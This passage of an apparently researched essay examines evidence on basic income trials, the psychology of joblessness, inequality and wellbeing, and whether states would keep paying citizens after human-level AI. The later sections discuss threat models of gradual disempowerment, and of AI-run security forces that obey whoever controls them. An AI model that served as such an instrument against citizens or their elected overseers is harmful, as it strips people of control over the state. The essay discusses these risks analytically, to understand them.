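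Bohmann and colleagues think the German and American results differed mainly because each German recipient controlled the whole payment. An American payment spread over a household of three came to about $333 per person, and most of it went on shared needs. The Germans also had health insurance and a stronger welfare state, so they could spend the money on changing their lives instead of on medical bills. This explanation is plausible, but it remains a guess made after seeing both results, because no trial has varied these conditions one at a time.

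There are also reasons to think the German figure is too high. The recipients reported their own wellbeing, and they came from a pool of about two million people who had volunteered for a basic income. The researchers planned to check stress by measuring the hormone cortisol in hair samples, but too few people supplied them. Bohmann and colleagues cite a study of Swedish lottery winners in which each $100,000 raised long-term life satisfaction by only 0.034 standard deviations. The German recipients gained about ten times as much from a total of €43,200. Regular payments may be that much better than a windfall because recipients don't have to decide how to manage a large sum. A second trial as generous as the German one would make this easier to believe.

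Even so, gratitude or enthusiasm is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because it barely changed for a year and a half after the money stopped. Payments can probably improve people's lives for a long time under favourable conditions, but the American result shows that they don't always do so, even for people who need the money more. OpenResearch concedes that cash can't solve chronic illness, a lack of childcare or expensive housing.

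### Payments to everyone in a place

Giving money to a thousand people scattered across 19 American counties can't noticeably change rents or wages there. Researchers have to pay nearly everyone in a community to see such effects. The charity GiveDirectly has been doing this in rural Kenya since 2017, in a study of 14,474 households in 295 villages, according to J-PAL's *The Effects of a Universal Basic Income during the Covid-19 Pandemic*.

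GiveDirectly promised every adult in some villages $22.50 a month for 12 years. In other villages, adults got the same monthly amount for two years or a single payment of about $500. A further group of villages got nothing. The average household had more than two adults, so the monthly payment came to about $50 per household, the figure Michigan Public (2023) gives.

In *Universal Basic Income*, Banerjee, Faye and colleagues (2023) compared the villages after about two years. Those with the 12-year promise had 25 per cent more non-farm businesses than the villages without payments, and the net revenue of such businesses was nearly double. Most of the growth came from small shops. People worked fewer hours on other people's farms and more for themselves, so their total hours barely changed. Workers from outside the villages took over the farm jobs, and wages rose. Recipients ate more protein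 and reported much less depression.

The length of the promise mattered even though the three groups had received about the same amount by then. Villages with the two-year payment started fewer businesses than those with the lump sum, and probably fewer than those with the 12-year promise. A lump sum is enough to stock a shop immediately, and someone who expects ten more years of payments can save or borrow for one, but two years of small payments offer neither advantage. People therefore respond to what they expect to receive as well as to what they have, which limits what we can learn about a permanent income from any short trial.

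Banerjee and colleagues detected no change in consumer prices in nearby markets, but their estimates were too imprecise to exclude a meaningful one. *Study* (Blair 2025), a post on GiveDirectly's blog, reports that giving 10,500 poor Kenyan households one-time payments of $1,000 each led to 2.5 times as much economic growth without causing inflation. Both results make sense in a poor region with spare capacity, where shops with idle staff and room on their shelves can sell more without raising prices.

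Land values, by contrast, rose by more than all the money the landowners' households had received, according to the owners' estimates. New buildings explain part of this increase, and the rest probably reflects how attractive the villages had become. The families became richer because they owned the land. Tenants would have faced higher rents, which fits the earlier argument that a basic income raises the price of whatever people can't make more of.

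A national basic income in an automated economy probably wouldn't produce the same boom. The villagers' money came from foreign donors and equalled about 15 per cent of what comparable villages spent. A national basic income funded by taxes moves spending from one group to another without adding any from outside. The villagers' switch to running shops also depended on outsiders who needed farm wages, and fewer people need those wages in a country that pays everybody.

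Alaska's dividend is closer to a test of a whole economy, because the state has paid it to nearly all residents every year since 1982, from a fund built on oil revenue. A 2022 study by Jones and Marinescu, reported by Bernhard and colleagues, found that the dividend had no effect on total employment but raised part-time work by 1.8 percentage points. Jones and Marinescu's explanation is that recipients spend the money locally, creating jobs that make up for any that people leave. But the dividend was only $1,606 in 2019, or about $134 a month, so few Alaskans could have stopped working because of it.

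The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, a tribe in North Carolina, has shared part of its casino's profits among all its members since the 1990s. In the early years this came to about $4,000 a year for each adult. Researchers were already following Cherokee and non-Cherokee children in the area, so they could compare families with and without the new income. In *Parents' Incomes and Children's Outcomes* (2010), Akee and colleagues found that in the poorest households, an extra $4,000 a year led to about one more year of education by age 21. It also made the children 22 per cent less likely to have committed a minor crime by age 16 or 17. The researchers thought better parenting was a likely reason.

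The tribe made these payments in large sums twice a year. Bruckner and colleagues, in *Positive Income Shocks and Accidental Deaths among Cherokee Indians* (2011), found more accidental deaths than expected in the months when the money arrived, perhaps because people drove more and used more alcohol and drugs. A state could reduce this danger by paying small amounts often, or by paying different people on different days.

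The Cherokee results suggest that a basic income should not be judged only by its effects on the adults who receive it. The American trial found no improvement in children's health, but it lasted three years, which is too short to see whether those children stay in school or out of trouble. In very poor places, the effects on children can appear sooner and be much larger. TIME (2026) reports a study in which infant mortality fell by 48 per cent in rural Kenyan households that received cash from GiveDirectly.

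### What applies when jobs are gone

The table compares the results on work.

| Place | Payment per person | Duration | Recipients | Effect on work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas and Illinois | $1,000 a month | 3 years | 1,000 people on low incomes | Employment down 3.9 points, 1–2 fewer hours a week |
| Germany | €1,200 a month | 3 years | 107 people living alone | No change in employment detected, about 1.3 fewer hours a week |
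| Finland | €560 a month | 2 years | 2,000 unemployed people | No change in employment detected |
| Rural Kenya | $22.50 a month | 12 years promised | Every adult in the chosen villages | Total hours unchanged, more self-employment |
| Alaska | $1,606 in 2019 | No end date | Nearly all residents | Employment unchanged, part-time work up 1.8 points |

Payments have different effects partly because people lack different things. A Kenyan farm worker could use a few hundred dollars to open a shop and work for herself, while a warehouse worker in Dallas was more likely to use the same money to take a few weeks off between jobs. The size and duration of payments also seem to matter among American trials, but not consistently. Vivalt and colleagues mention a trial in Chelsea, Massachusetts, that paid $400 a month for nine months and had no significant effect on employment. They also mention one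 in Compton, California, that paid $450 a month for two years and moderately reduced recipients' other income. A third trial paid new mothers $333 a month for six years and had no detectable effect on their employment.

This evidence is good enough to reject the prediction that people will abandon work in large numbers as soon as they have a basic income. The German result is the most useful because the payment was close to the poverty line for a single person. Recipients could just about have lived on it, and nearly all of them kept working. But the evidence also weakens the hopeful prediction, common among supporters, that people with money and free time will turn to study, care and new businesses. Some do, but the Americans spent most of their extra time on leisure.

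None of this settles how people would respond to a comfortable income for life. Recipients in the American and German trials knew when the payments would end, and anyone who left a good job would have had to look for another within three years. In Texas and Illinois, the drop in work grew during the trial and then seemed to shrink near the end, when recipients looked for jobs more actively. The drop would probably have been larger if the payments had been permanent.

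After the payments stopped, the gap in employment and earnings between the two groups shrank and was no longer statistically significant, though it was still fairly large. This gives some support to the idea that people who choose to live on a basic income can go back to work if the government cuts it. But they can do so only while employers still want to hire them.

It is less clear what would change if everyone else stopped working too. Free time is worth more when friends are also free, so people might spend even more time with friends than the extra 1.3 hours a week that the German recipients did. But some of the recipients' satisfaction may have come from having €1,200 a month more than similar people around them, an advantage that a universal payment wouldn't give them. In Kenya, depression fell even though the whole village received the money, so getting ahead of the neighbours can't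 be the only thing that helps. However, the villagers were also escaping extreme poverty, so the same effect might not appear in a rich country like Germany.

Private donors funded most of the trials, so the results don't show how owners would respond to the taxes that a national basic income needs. They also don't show how a payment large enough to live on would affect prices across a rich country, or what happens to people who grow up without expecting to work. The 12-year payments in Kenya come closest to testing the last of these, because some children there will spend most of their school years in households with a guaranteed income, but their parents still farm and trade.

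The German evidence of improved mental health has a similar limit. Bohmann and colleagues suspect that recipients did well partly because they kept their jobs, which gave them company, a routine and a sense of purpose as well as wages. If they are right, the best evidence that a basic income makes people happier comes from people who also had jobs, and it doesn't show how they would have felt with the payment alone.

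## Whether people can live well without jobs

People who live on a basic income without a job lose whatever the job gave them besides wages. In *Employment status, psychological needs, and mental health*, Paul, Scholl and colleagues (2023) test five such benefits identified by the psychologist Marie Jahoda. A job structures people's days and weeks, brings them regular contact with others outside the family, includes them in a collective purpose, gives them status, and keeps them active. Jahoda called these benefits the *latent functions* of employment because they are side effects of work, whose obvious purpose is to earn money.

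She claimed that everyone needs them, and that in modern societies only employment provides enough of them, regularly enough, to keep people mentally well. Hobbies and volunteering help, but she thought people tend to be idle unless somebody else sets them goals. If she was right, even a generous basic income would leave most people in this scenario worse off in ways that money can't fix.

Paul and colleagues combined the results of many earlier studies and found that employed people reported more of all five benefits than unemployed people. Students came fairly close to the employed. Retired people lacked the benefits almost as much as the unemployed, although they were not short of money in the same way. Results for homemakers were in the direction Jahoda predicted but were not statistically significant. Together with money, the five benefits accounted for 19 per cent of the variation in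 mental health.

That is a substantial link, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.44, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained. It also doesn't show which causes which, because depression can make people see fewer friends and lose track of their days. The result for students is encouraging for a society without jobs, because a university provides a timetable, company and goals without employing its students. However, most students are there partly to get a job afterwards.

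### A village that lost its factory

Jahoda developed her theory from a study of Marienthal, an Austrian village of 1,486 people built around a textile factory. The factory shut down in stages between July 1929 and February 1930. When researchers arrived in late 1931, only about one family in five had a member in regular work.

In *Marienthal*, Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel explain that no member of their team was to be there merely as an observer. The team gave out about 200 pieces of second-hand clothing, after visiting 100 families to ask what each needed. Two doctors ran a free clinic on Saturdays, and other members taught dressmaking patterns and gymnastics. While doing this work, the team compiled files on all 478 families, collected 80 people's accounts of how they had spent a day, and copied the records of the library, the shops and the clubs.

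*An unemployed village* (Lazarsfeld, 1932) reports that children took plenty of food to school just after their parents received unemployment relief and went hungry just before the next payment. The researchers counted the children's packed lunches because parents had given conflicting accounts of them.

The villagers had far more free time than before and did less with it. They borrowed half as many books from the free library. Many stopped reading newspapers even when they were free, and left political organisations that no longer charged them a subscription. They became unpunctual and couldn't say how they had spent the day. The Christmas presents their children asked for cost 1.5 schillings on average, compared with 4 schillings for schoolmates from villages with less unemployment.

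The men suffered more than the women from having nothing to do. The researchers hid and timed people walking down the main street, and found that the men walked more slowly and stopped more often. They concluded that the women, though they had lost their wages, still had work because running a household filled their days.

Lazarsfeld sorted the villagers into three groups by attitude. The incomes in his preliminary figures are monthly averages, and 34 schillings was worth about $58 in 2000 prices.

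| Attitude | Share of villagers | Monthly income |
|---|---|---|
| Unbroken: still making plans and trying to improve things | 14% | 34 schillings |
| Resigned: expecting little and just coping | 47% | 30 schillings |
| Broken: no longer trying | 39% | 23 schillings |

Nearly everyone in the table was out of work, so joblessness can't explain why some people gave up and others didn't. Poverty might, since the unbroken had almost 50% more to live on than the broken, though the more energetic villagers may also have found more ways to earn a little. Marienthal can't isolate the effect of having no job, because the villagers were also poor. Half of all suppers were coffee and a little bread, and relief fell the longer a person was out of work, so people could expect to become even poorer. A reliable basic income would remove much of that pressure. Lazarsfeld later called parts of the method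 naive, because the team had never stated how it chose its samples and had devised its categories by intuition.

One comparison supports Jahoda's view that people need others to organise their activity. Some fifty women attended the pattern course twice a week, and it was so popular that the team extended it. But an essay competition that young people had to enter on their own initiative failed because hardly anyone responded.

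### From unemployed to retired

Retirement in Germany offers a better way to separate the effects of joblessness from those of poverty. When long-term unemployed people retire there, their daily routine and income change little. They still have no job, but nobody expects them to look for one anymore. *Changing Identity* (Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, 2011) uses a German survey that followed the same people from 1984 to 2009 and asked them each year to rate their life satisfaction from 0 to 10.

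| Before retirement | People | Satisfaction in the year before | Satisfaction after retiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employed | 2,115 | 7.17 | 7.16 |
| Unemployed for at least two years | 696 | 6.12 | 6.47 |

When the unemployed retired, their satisfaction rose by 0.35 points, about 0.17 standard deviations, which closed a third of the gap between them and people who retired from jobs. According to Marginal Revolution's *What happens when the unemployed retire?* (2014), this is about twice the increase in happiness that newlyweds experience. Average satisfaction stayed flat among people who retired from jobs, although 31 per cent became more satisfied and 31 per cent became less satisfied.

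Hetschko and colleagues think the unemployed feel better when they retire because they judge themselves by what society expects of them, and it expects people of working age, but not pensioners, to have jobs. After adjustment for health, income and family circumstances, unemployed men with no earlier long spell out of work gained 0.41 points more than similar men retiring from jobs. For women, the difference was only 0.03 points, although women who had also been unemployed earlier in life clearly gained. The difference between men and women fits this explanation if the expectation to work was stronger for men.

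Relief at no longer having to apply for jobs might explain part of the improvement, although the researchers tried to allow for this. They also included only retirees who said they didn't intend to work again, and people who have accepted retirement are likely to be happier with it. But in slides summarising their checks, Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb report an even larger improvement among people who retired because of an outside event, which makes it more likely that retiring caused the improvement.

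The people who retired from unemployment remained less satisfied than other pensioners, but most of that gap seems to predate their last spell of unemployment. Among 258 of them who still had a job three years before retiring, average satisfaction was 6.31 in work, 6.25 while unemployed and 6.61 after retirement. The small fall when they lost their jobs suggests that unemployment is easier to bear when a pension is close, so these figures may understate its effect on a thirty-year-old.

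These results do not fit Jahoda's theory well. Retired people lack structure, contact and the other latent functions almost as much as the unemployed, yet people who leave a job for retirement are on average just as satisfied as before. Hetschko and colleagues conclude that unemployment does lasting harm solely because the unemployed fail to meet the social norm. That conclusion is too strong, because people of about 60 who have accepted retirement may need less structure and company from work than younger people do. Still, the results make it unlikely that everybody needs a job to be content.

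How people judge their lives can also differ from how they feel during the day. Hetschko and colleagues cite a study by Knabe and others in which long-term unemployed people had about as many good and bad feelings over a day as people with jobs. They were sadder than workers when doing the same things, but they spent more of the day on things they enjoyed. They still rated their lives as a whole much lower. These life ratings probably matter more for a society's stability, because people decide whether to put up with an arrangement by asking how their lives are going.

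### When almost nobody works

If unemployment hurts because it breaks a social norm, it should hurt less where it is common. Hetschko and colleagues review several studies that support this. In Britain, the gap in well-being between people with and without jobs narrows when regional unemployment rises, and researchers have found similar patterns in Australia, South Africa and Germany. Stutzer and Lalive used regional support for cutting unemployment benefits as a measure of the local work ethic, and found a smaller gap where that ethic was weaker.

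The difference could also narrow because workers in a depressed region fear for their own jobs, without the unemployed feeling any better. In Marienthal, nearly everyone was unemployed, and this didn't spare them from apathy. It may have spared them something worse, since Jahoda and colleagues saw none of the extreme symptoms that others had reported among German vagrants, and suggested that a close-knit village can keep functioning for longer.

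The norm of working can clearly outlast the jobs, at least for a few years. Hetschko and colleagues argue that this is partly because people who hope to work again keep comparing themselves with those who do. A society waiting for wages to recover, as they do in one of Korinek and Suh's simulations, might have too little work for everyone, but enough hope of it that people without jobs still feel like failures.

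A state could try to speed up the change by giving people on a basic income a respectable status, as a pension does for the old. But most pensioners have worked for decades, so other people think they have earned their pensions. A 25-year-old who has never had a job can't make the same claim. The few jobs that survive, such as judge or priest, might also gain prestige by being rare, which would make everyone else more aware of what they lacked.

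### Whether to keep jobs for their own sake

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that within a century, people in the leading economies would be four to eight times as rich and might work only fifteen hours a week. Their remaining problem would be how to live "wisely and agreeably and well". He expected this to be hard because people had learned for generations to strive and not to enjoy, and he feared a general "nervous breakdown". For the transition, he proposed sharing the remaining work in short shifts so that everyone still had a little to do. This plan depends on having time to adjust, but human-level AI might cause wages to collapse within a few years.

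The philosopher John Danaher would be glad to see paid work disappear. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), he argues that it is bad for most people in ways they can't fix by changing employer. Bosses have too much power over workers' lives, jobs are insecure, rewards are unfair, and work spreads into free time. He worries more about automation outside work, because people may lose the chance to achieve anything important if machines make the discoveries and solve the moral and practical problems. He suggests that people could build lives around games, crafts and other pursuits whose goals they set themselves.

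Jahoda and Danaher disagree about whether a voluntary pursuit can replace an obligation. A serious chess club gives its members a timetable, company, activity and a ranking. But it may not make them feel useful, and they don't have to turn up on a bad morning.

Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) distinguishes a society where people don't need to work for a living from a harder case, where they have no practical reason to do anything. In the harder case, a drug keeps people fit without exercise, and machines bring up children better than their parents can. People would then need pleasure, interesting experiences, and purposes that they invent or that arise from their ties to others, such as keeping up a family tradition. A society with human-level AI but no superintelligence is much closer to the first case. People there still have to exercise to stay fit and practise to play the piano, so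 they have plenty of ordinary reasons to make an effort even when nobody pays them.

Korinek lists the distribution of "meaning & agency" among his concerns and asks whether work should be mandatory. In *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, he and Megan Juelfs conclude that as machines earn more and labour becomes less valuable, society should phase out work, starting with people who produce little and dislike their jobs. Anyone who enjoys a job can keep it even at very low pay, so enjoyment alone doesn't justify a subsidy. The state has a reason to encourage work only if the work benefits other people, for example by strengthening social ties or political stability, or if workers underestimate how much it benefits them.

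Suppose a job produces $3 worth of goods an hour, and the worker would give up $5 to avoid that hour. The job then wastes $2 an hour. But if spending that hour with the worker is worth $4 to colleagues, the job is worth keeping, and a subsidy of just over $2 an hour would persuade the worker to stay. If the same people could meet in a choir that they enjoyed, they would have each other's company without the subsidy. Korinek and Juelfs think society should develop such alternatives in the long run.

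The retirement results favour their conclusion over compulsory work. A compulsory job that everybody knows a machine could do better might fill the day but would be a poor source of status or purpose. The Marienthal evidence, though weak, suggests that a state also shouldn't just pay people and leave them to fill the time alone. It could also fund courses, teams and clubs that meet at fixed times and where people notice when a member is missing.

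### Living beside great fortunes

Most neighbours in this society would receive the same payment, while a few owners could have incomes hundreds or thousands of times as large. People seem to compare themselves with those around them. The economist Erzo Luttmer found in *Neighbors as Negatives* (2005) that Americans with the same income were less happy where their neighbours earned more. Equal payments would reduce such comparisons, although neighbours would still differ in inheritance and savings.

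The gap between the majority and the owners is a separate issue. In November 2025, *Nature* published a meta-analysis by Nicolas Sommet and colleagues that combined 168 studies of 11.4 million people in 38,335 places (discussed in Conversable Economist's *Economic inequality does not cause lower subjective ratings of well being*, 2026). According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Meta-analytical effect of economic inequality on well-being or mental health* (2025), people in more unequal areas did not report lower well-being. The odds ratio was 0.979, where 1 would mean no association. Centre LIVES's *Meta analysis challenges link between economic inequality and mental health*, from Sommet's own research centre, adds that the average effect was equivalent to zero. This means the researchers could rule out an effect large enough to matter, which is stronger than failing to find one.

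Earlier work had found some harm from income inequality, mostly small. *The association between income inequality and adult mental health* cites one meta-analysis in which the risk of depression was 19 per cent higher in more unequal populations, and another, on mental health problems in general, which found a difference of only 0.06 standard deviations. Sommet and Elliot (2022), in *The effects of U.S. county and state income inequality on self-reported happiness*, had already found effects equivalent to zero within the United States.

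The *Nature* result is reassuring, with two exceptions that matter here. According to the rest of the abstract, also on Marginal Revolution, inequality did go with worse mental health in low-income samples and with lower well-being where inflation was high. If rents absorb much of the basic income, most of the population could fall within these exceptions. The abstract also lists 80 per cent of the studies as at high risk of bias, though it gives the findings of no effect a higher confidence rating than the findings of harm. No country on record has been as unequal as a fully automated one might become, so applying the result to that society means extrapolating well beyond the data.

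*Mind the gap* (2025) used data from 71 countries and found that perceived inequality predicted personal well-being more strongly than measured inequality did. People who perceived more inequality also reported a wider gap between how happy they were and how happy they wanted to be. Unhappy people may notice inequality more, but if perceiving inequality also makes people less happy, displays of wealth could reduce happiness even when everyone has enough.

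Zvi cites the *Nature* study to support his view that great fortunes needn't bother people who have plenty. The study supports him on contentment but is much weaker evidence about resentment, because people can be satisfied with their own lives and still think the owners have no right to their fortunes. Many people in today's unequal countries also hope that they or their children will move up through work. Inequality might become harder to tolerate once that route has closed, and there is no data on a rich society where it has.

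### Unhappiness and unrest

According to Marcus, in *Austria*, the Austrian Social Democratic leader Otto Bauer suggested studying Marienthal to settle a debate about whether long unemployment made workers apathetic or revolutionary. The researchers found resignation and a loss of interest in politics. Clavey (2019) places their work within the Marxist debates of the time. If anything, this makes the finding more credible, since it was unwelcome to people hoping for a revolution.

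But conflict continued in the village. Lazarsfeld reports that villagers denounced one another to the authorities more often each year, as though quarrels had moved from party meetings to the street. Meanwhile, the local nationalist clubs were merging with a new branch of the Nazi party. A mostly passive population can therefore include an active and dangerous minority.

Later research also gives little support to the idea that idleness alone makes people rebel. In *Do Working Men Rebel?* (2011), Berman, Callen and colleagues compared districts of Afghanistan, Iraq and the Philippines and found that insurgents did not tend to attack the government more where unemployment was higher. War zones are a poor model for a rich country, but if idleness reliably caused violence, the effect should have been visible there. Taking money away is riskier. In *Austerity and Anarchy* (2020), Ponticelli and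 Voth studied European countries from 1919 to 2008 and found more unrest after governments cut their budgets, even after accounting for economic downturns.

Joblessness is much more clearly linked to unhappiness than to revolt, and cutting the basic income would probably cause more unrest than decades of living on it. But protests need organisers. If most people have gradually left parties and unions by then, as the people of Marienthal did, a government might be able to cut the payment without much resistance.

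## Whether those in power would keep paying

A government that can cut a basic income without much resistance still needs a reason to do so. Several writers think AGI would supply one, because people without jobs would have nothing left that the state needs. Their argument has four steps:

1. States came to serve ordinary people largely because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and feared their strikes and revolts.
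2. With AGI, machines can do the work, produce the taxable income and fight the wars, and they can also help to suppress a revolt.
3. Over time, states stop spending on people they neither need nor fear.
4. A basic income therefore continues only as long as the people in power are willing to pay it.

If the argument is right, nothing would reliably restore payments after a cut, so the arrangement wouldn't be stable even if goodwill kept payments going for years.

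### Who would stop paying

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare AGI to oil. They think states and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and can threaten those in power with votes or revolt. A *rentier state* lives mainly on income from a resource such as oil, rather than on taxes on its people's work, so it gains little by educating them. AGI would put every state in that position. Once AI companies supply most of the revenue, a government gets no return on schools or on support for the unemployed, and Drago and Laine expect it to cut both.

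In an earlier essay, written alone and later included as a chapter of the book, Laine is less worried about poverty. He accepts that governments might introduce a basic income and asks what would happen next. Today even billionaires struggle to turn money into results, because the most talented people are rare, hard to recognise and often unwilling to sell their time. AI that anyone can copy removes that obstacle, so money buys more, while talented people without money lose their chance to reach the top. The result could be a comfortable society in which the payments never stop but nobody ever moves up or down.

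In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) argues that the danger comes from the choices of a rich elite. A feudal lord needed peasants to grow his food, and he relied on a steward, a butcher, a blacksmith and many others to run his estate. An owner with enough robots needs none of them. In Carvalho's example, a family with a car factory converts it to make household robots, which then grow food and cotton on the family's land. The family no longer sells anything, so the state has no sales, wages or profits to tax. Families like this could lose touch with everyone else and would have no incentive to support a basic income. Carvalho presents this as a tail risk, an unlikely but catastrophic outcome.

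*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that citizens could lose their influence over the state without a selfish elite, or anyone else, intending it. Citizens influence the state openly, for example by voting, and also without trying to, because the state can't run without their labour and cooperation. They would lose influence as governments and firms handed one task after another to AI because it was cheaper and faster, and those that refused would lose ground to those that didn't. The paper separates *relative* disempowerment, in which people live well but no longer steer the economy or the state, from *absolute* disempowerment, in which they can't meet basic needs. A society on a basic income could suffer the relative kind for decades while looking prosperous. It would reach the absolute kind if, for instance, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy and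 the government saw no reason to step in.

According to *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), accounts of gradual disempowerment assume that AI keeps progressing. In this scenario it stops at human level, which weakens some of their claims. Kulveit and colleagues fear laws and official decisions too complex for any person to follow, but citizens could ask an AI as able as the government's to explain them. The main argument still holds, because AI only has to match workers, soldiers and officials to replace them.

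These writers disagree about what causes the problem, and so about what would help. Better leaders could solve it if the cause is selfish owners, but would achieve much less if the cause is competition. Drago and Laine warn that a country that taxes AI to fund a basic income could fall behind one that doesn't. Suppose two countries are equally rich, and one pays out 12.6 per cent of GDP, the cost of Bourne's $1,000 a month, while the other invests the same amount in machines. If three units of capital produce one unit of output a year, the second country grows about four percentage points faster and is roughly twice as large after 20 years. This is close to the worst case, because untaxed owners would spend some of the money on themselves, and each extra machine would add less output if land or energy ran short. But even half that gap might alarm a government that feared an attack.

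### Why elites shared power in the past

Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive to citizens because they relied on them for labour, taxes and military service. A state that wanted skilled workers and willing soldiers had a reason to build schools and grant political rights. Drago and Laine give a much older example. Bronze was so scarce that only a small elite could fight with bronze weapons from chariots, and they dominated the battlefield. Iron was common enough to equip mass infantry, and power and wealth became less concentrated. An army of robots controlled by a few people would again give a small elite military dominance.

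The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson offered a different explanation in 2000, which Carvalho adopts. They argued that nineteenth-century European elites gave up wealth and power to prevent riots, strikes and revolution. In their theory, promising more generous spending wasn't enough, because elites could break the promise once the unrest ended. Extending the vote made it much harder to break.

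In this theory elites act out of fear, and automation doesn't remove fear as directly as it removes the need for labour. Employers stop needing workers as soon as machines are cheaper. A state can stop fearing a revolt only if it has machines that can watch and fight, and that obey the people in charge of them. There is some evidence that machine surveillance already works. Carvalho cites research by Beraja, Kao and colleagues, who found that local governments in China responded to unrest by buying facial-recognition systems, and that the purchases reduced later unrest.

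Acemoglu and Robinson's theory also gives the best reason for hope. In it, elites conceded the vote because it would still bind them after the danger had passed, and people in today's democracies already have the vote. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI, similarly answers fears of disempowerment by arguing that people will keep the power to vote, choose representatives and regulate AI. If nine voters in ten live on a basic income, a party that promises to abolish it should lose badly.

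But a vote has an effect only if officials, police officers and soldiers carry out the winners' decisions. Kulveit and colleagues stress that human security forces limit a government because they come from the population and can refuse an order. Robots might also refuse unlawful orders if built to, or they might obey whoever controls their software. The dependence argument is therefore much weaker in a country where elected bodies and courts control the machines than in one where a president or a company does. A country could also keep people in its police, courts and army even if machines were cheaper, but military competition would make that expensive.

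Automation affects other explanations for democracy differently. Trammell and Ho (2026) note in *Controlling the capital after AGI* that industry gathered workers in cities and gave employers a reason to want them literate, which also made strikes easier to organise. People living on a basic income have no work to withdraw and no workplace to bring them together. Carvalho mentions other economists who trace reform to rivalry within the elite. Rival owners would still exist after full automation, and one of them might seek the public's support, but only if the public had votes or some other power to offer.

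Historians can't rerun the nineteenth century to see which of these causes mattered most. Being useful seems very likely to have helped ordinary people win rights. It is much less certain that they would lose those rights when they stopped being useful, since what was needed to create an institution may not be needed to keep it.

### What oil does to governments

Oil states are the closest existing test, because their governments have long had revenue that doesn't depend on most people's work. Countries usually become more democratic as they get richer, but *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) found that countries where oil and minerals made up a larger share of the economy tended to be less democratic.

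In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2007) objected that comparing countries can't show what oil did to any of them, because a country like Venezuela differs from one like Denmark in many ways besides its oil. So they tracked each country's score on a standard measure of democracy and the share of its government revenue from oil or minerals, starting before it became a major exporter. They also compared exporters with similar neighbours. When Venezuela found oil in 1917, for example, it was about as poor and authoritarian as Colombia, which found almost none. They concluded that growing dependence on resources had no effect on democracy. A later version, published in 2011, used data going back to 1800 and reached the same result.

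Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed those data and found that each side was right about a different period. The 2011 study covered more than 200 years, but no country produced $100 worth of oil per person until 1918. Only four did in 1949, and 49 did by 2006. From 1940 to 1980, countries above that threshold became democratic at almost exactly the same rate as the others. After 1980, the others became democratic at more than twice the rate of the oil producers, or five times the rate if the threshold is $500.

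Andersen and Ross attribute the change to who received the money. Until the late 1960s, a handful of Western companies kept most of the profit from oil in poorer countries. In the 1970s, governments nationalised the industry or forced the companies to give them better terms, and the profit went to the rulers. Other things also changed around 1980, which makes the effect of oil money harder to isolate. But Andersen and Ross still find the effect when they compare each country with its own past and account for worldwide changes in each year. Ross (2013) reviews the wider literature in *The Politics of the Resource Curse* and finds robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer.

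If AI companies keep their profits, the state has little money to fund a basic income. But if the state collects a large part of the profits, it comes to resemble an oil state after nationalisation, with plenty of money and little need to tax its citizens. Everyone would pay the consumption tax that Korinek and Lockwood prefer, but people whose only income is a basic income would be handing back some of the state's own money, so the state would still not depend on them for revenue.

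The evidence on whether payments would continue is weaker than it first appears. Andersen and Ross study why autocracies don't become democracies, not whether established democracies collapse. And the usual explanation for why oil autocracies last is that rulers use the money to lower taxes and spend more on supporters. If that is right, these rulers stay in power partly because they keep paying people, or at least the people whose support they need, so citizens may keep their income even if oil leaves them without a say in government.

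### Why some oil rulers are generous

Oman and Equatorial Guinea show how differently autocrats with similar resource income can treat their citizens. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of the two by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s, then each had a single autocrat for decades, and both received slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people stayed extremely poor while the president's circle took the money.

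Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share as much as they must to stay in power. Where revolt was a credible threat, as in Oman and most of the other Gulf monarchies, rulers built welfare states. Oman's sultan spent his first years in power fighting a rebellion in the southern province of Dhofar. This fits Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, except that Omanis got services rather than a binding vote.

Drago and Laine don't think a society with AGI could rely on the threat of revolt. A ruler who pays to prevent a revolt can return to repression later, and cheap armed drones and constant surveillance would make revolts much less of a threat. They are probably right about drones. But Oman's public services kept improving for more than 30 years after the rebellion ended, so generosity that began in fear can outlast the immediate danger. It may have lasted because the sultan still feared another revolt,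 or because citizens had come to see the services as a right. Only the second explanation would apply in a state that no revolt could threaten.

The Gulf monarchies also allow a comparison between citizens and foreign workers in the same country. In Qatar, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners outnumber citizens and do most of the work in private firms. Citizens have access to well-paid government jobs, help with housing, and free schooling and health care. Foreign workers are paid a wage but get few of these benefits, usually need a sponsor to live in the country, and can almost never become citizens.

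These countries treat their citizens better than the foreigners, even though they depend on the foreigners' labour. Each foreign worker has little bargaining power because an employer can recruit another from abroad, and the government can deport anyone who organises a strike. Citizens have family ties to officials and a recognised claim on the oil. Needing people's labour is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a state to treat them well. Recognised membership can give people much of the protection that, according to the dependence argument, comes from their labour.

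A state can also restrict who receives a basic income. If it excludes half the population, it can pay the other half twice as much at no extra cost to the owners. Pressure to exclude immigrants, their children or people with a criminal record could therefore come from other recipients, and those excluded would have no job to fall back on. A basic income might survive for a century while covering fewer people in each generation.

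### Norway had a democracy first

Norway gets around 30 per cent of its state revenue from oil and is one of the richest and best-governed countries in the world. Drago and Laine accept that it proves a country can escape the resource curse through good institutions. They also quote the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, who points out that when Norway found oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials, working courts and a critical press. Masi and Ricciuti (2019), whom they also cite, found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already fairly democratic did not.

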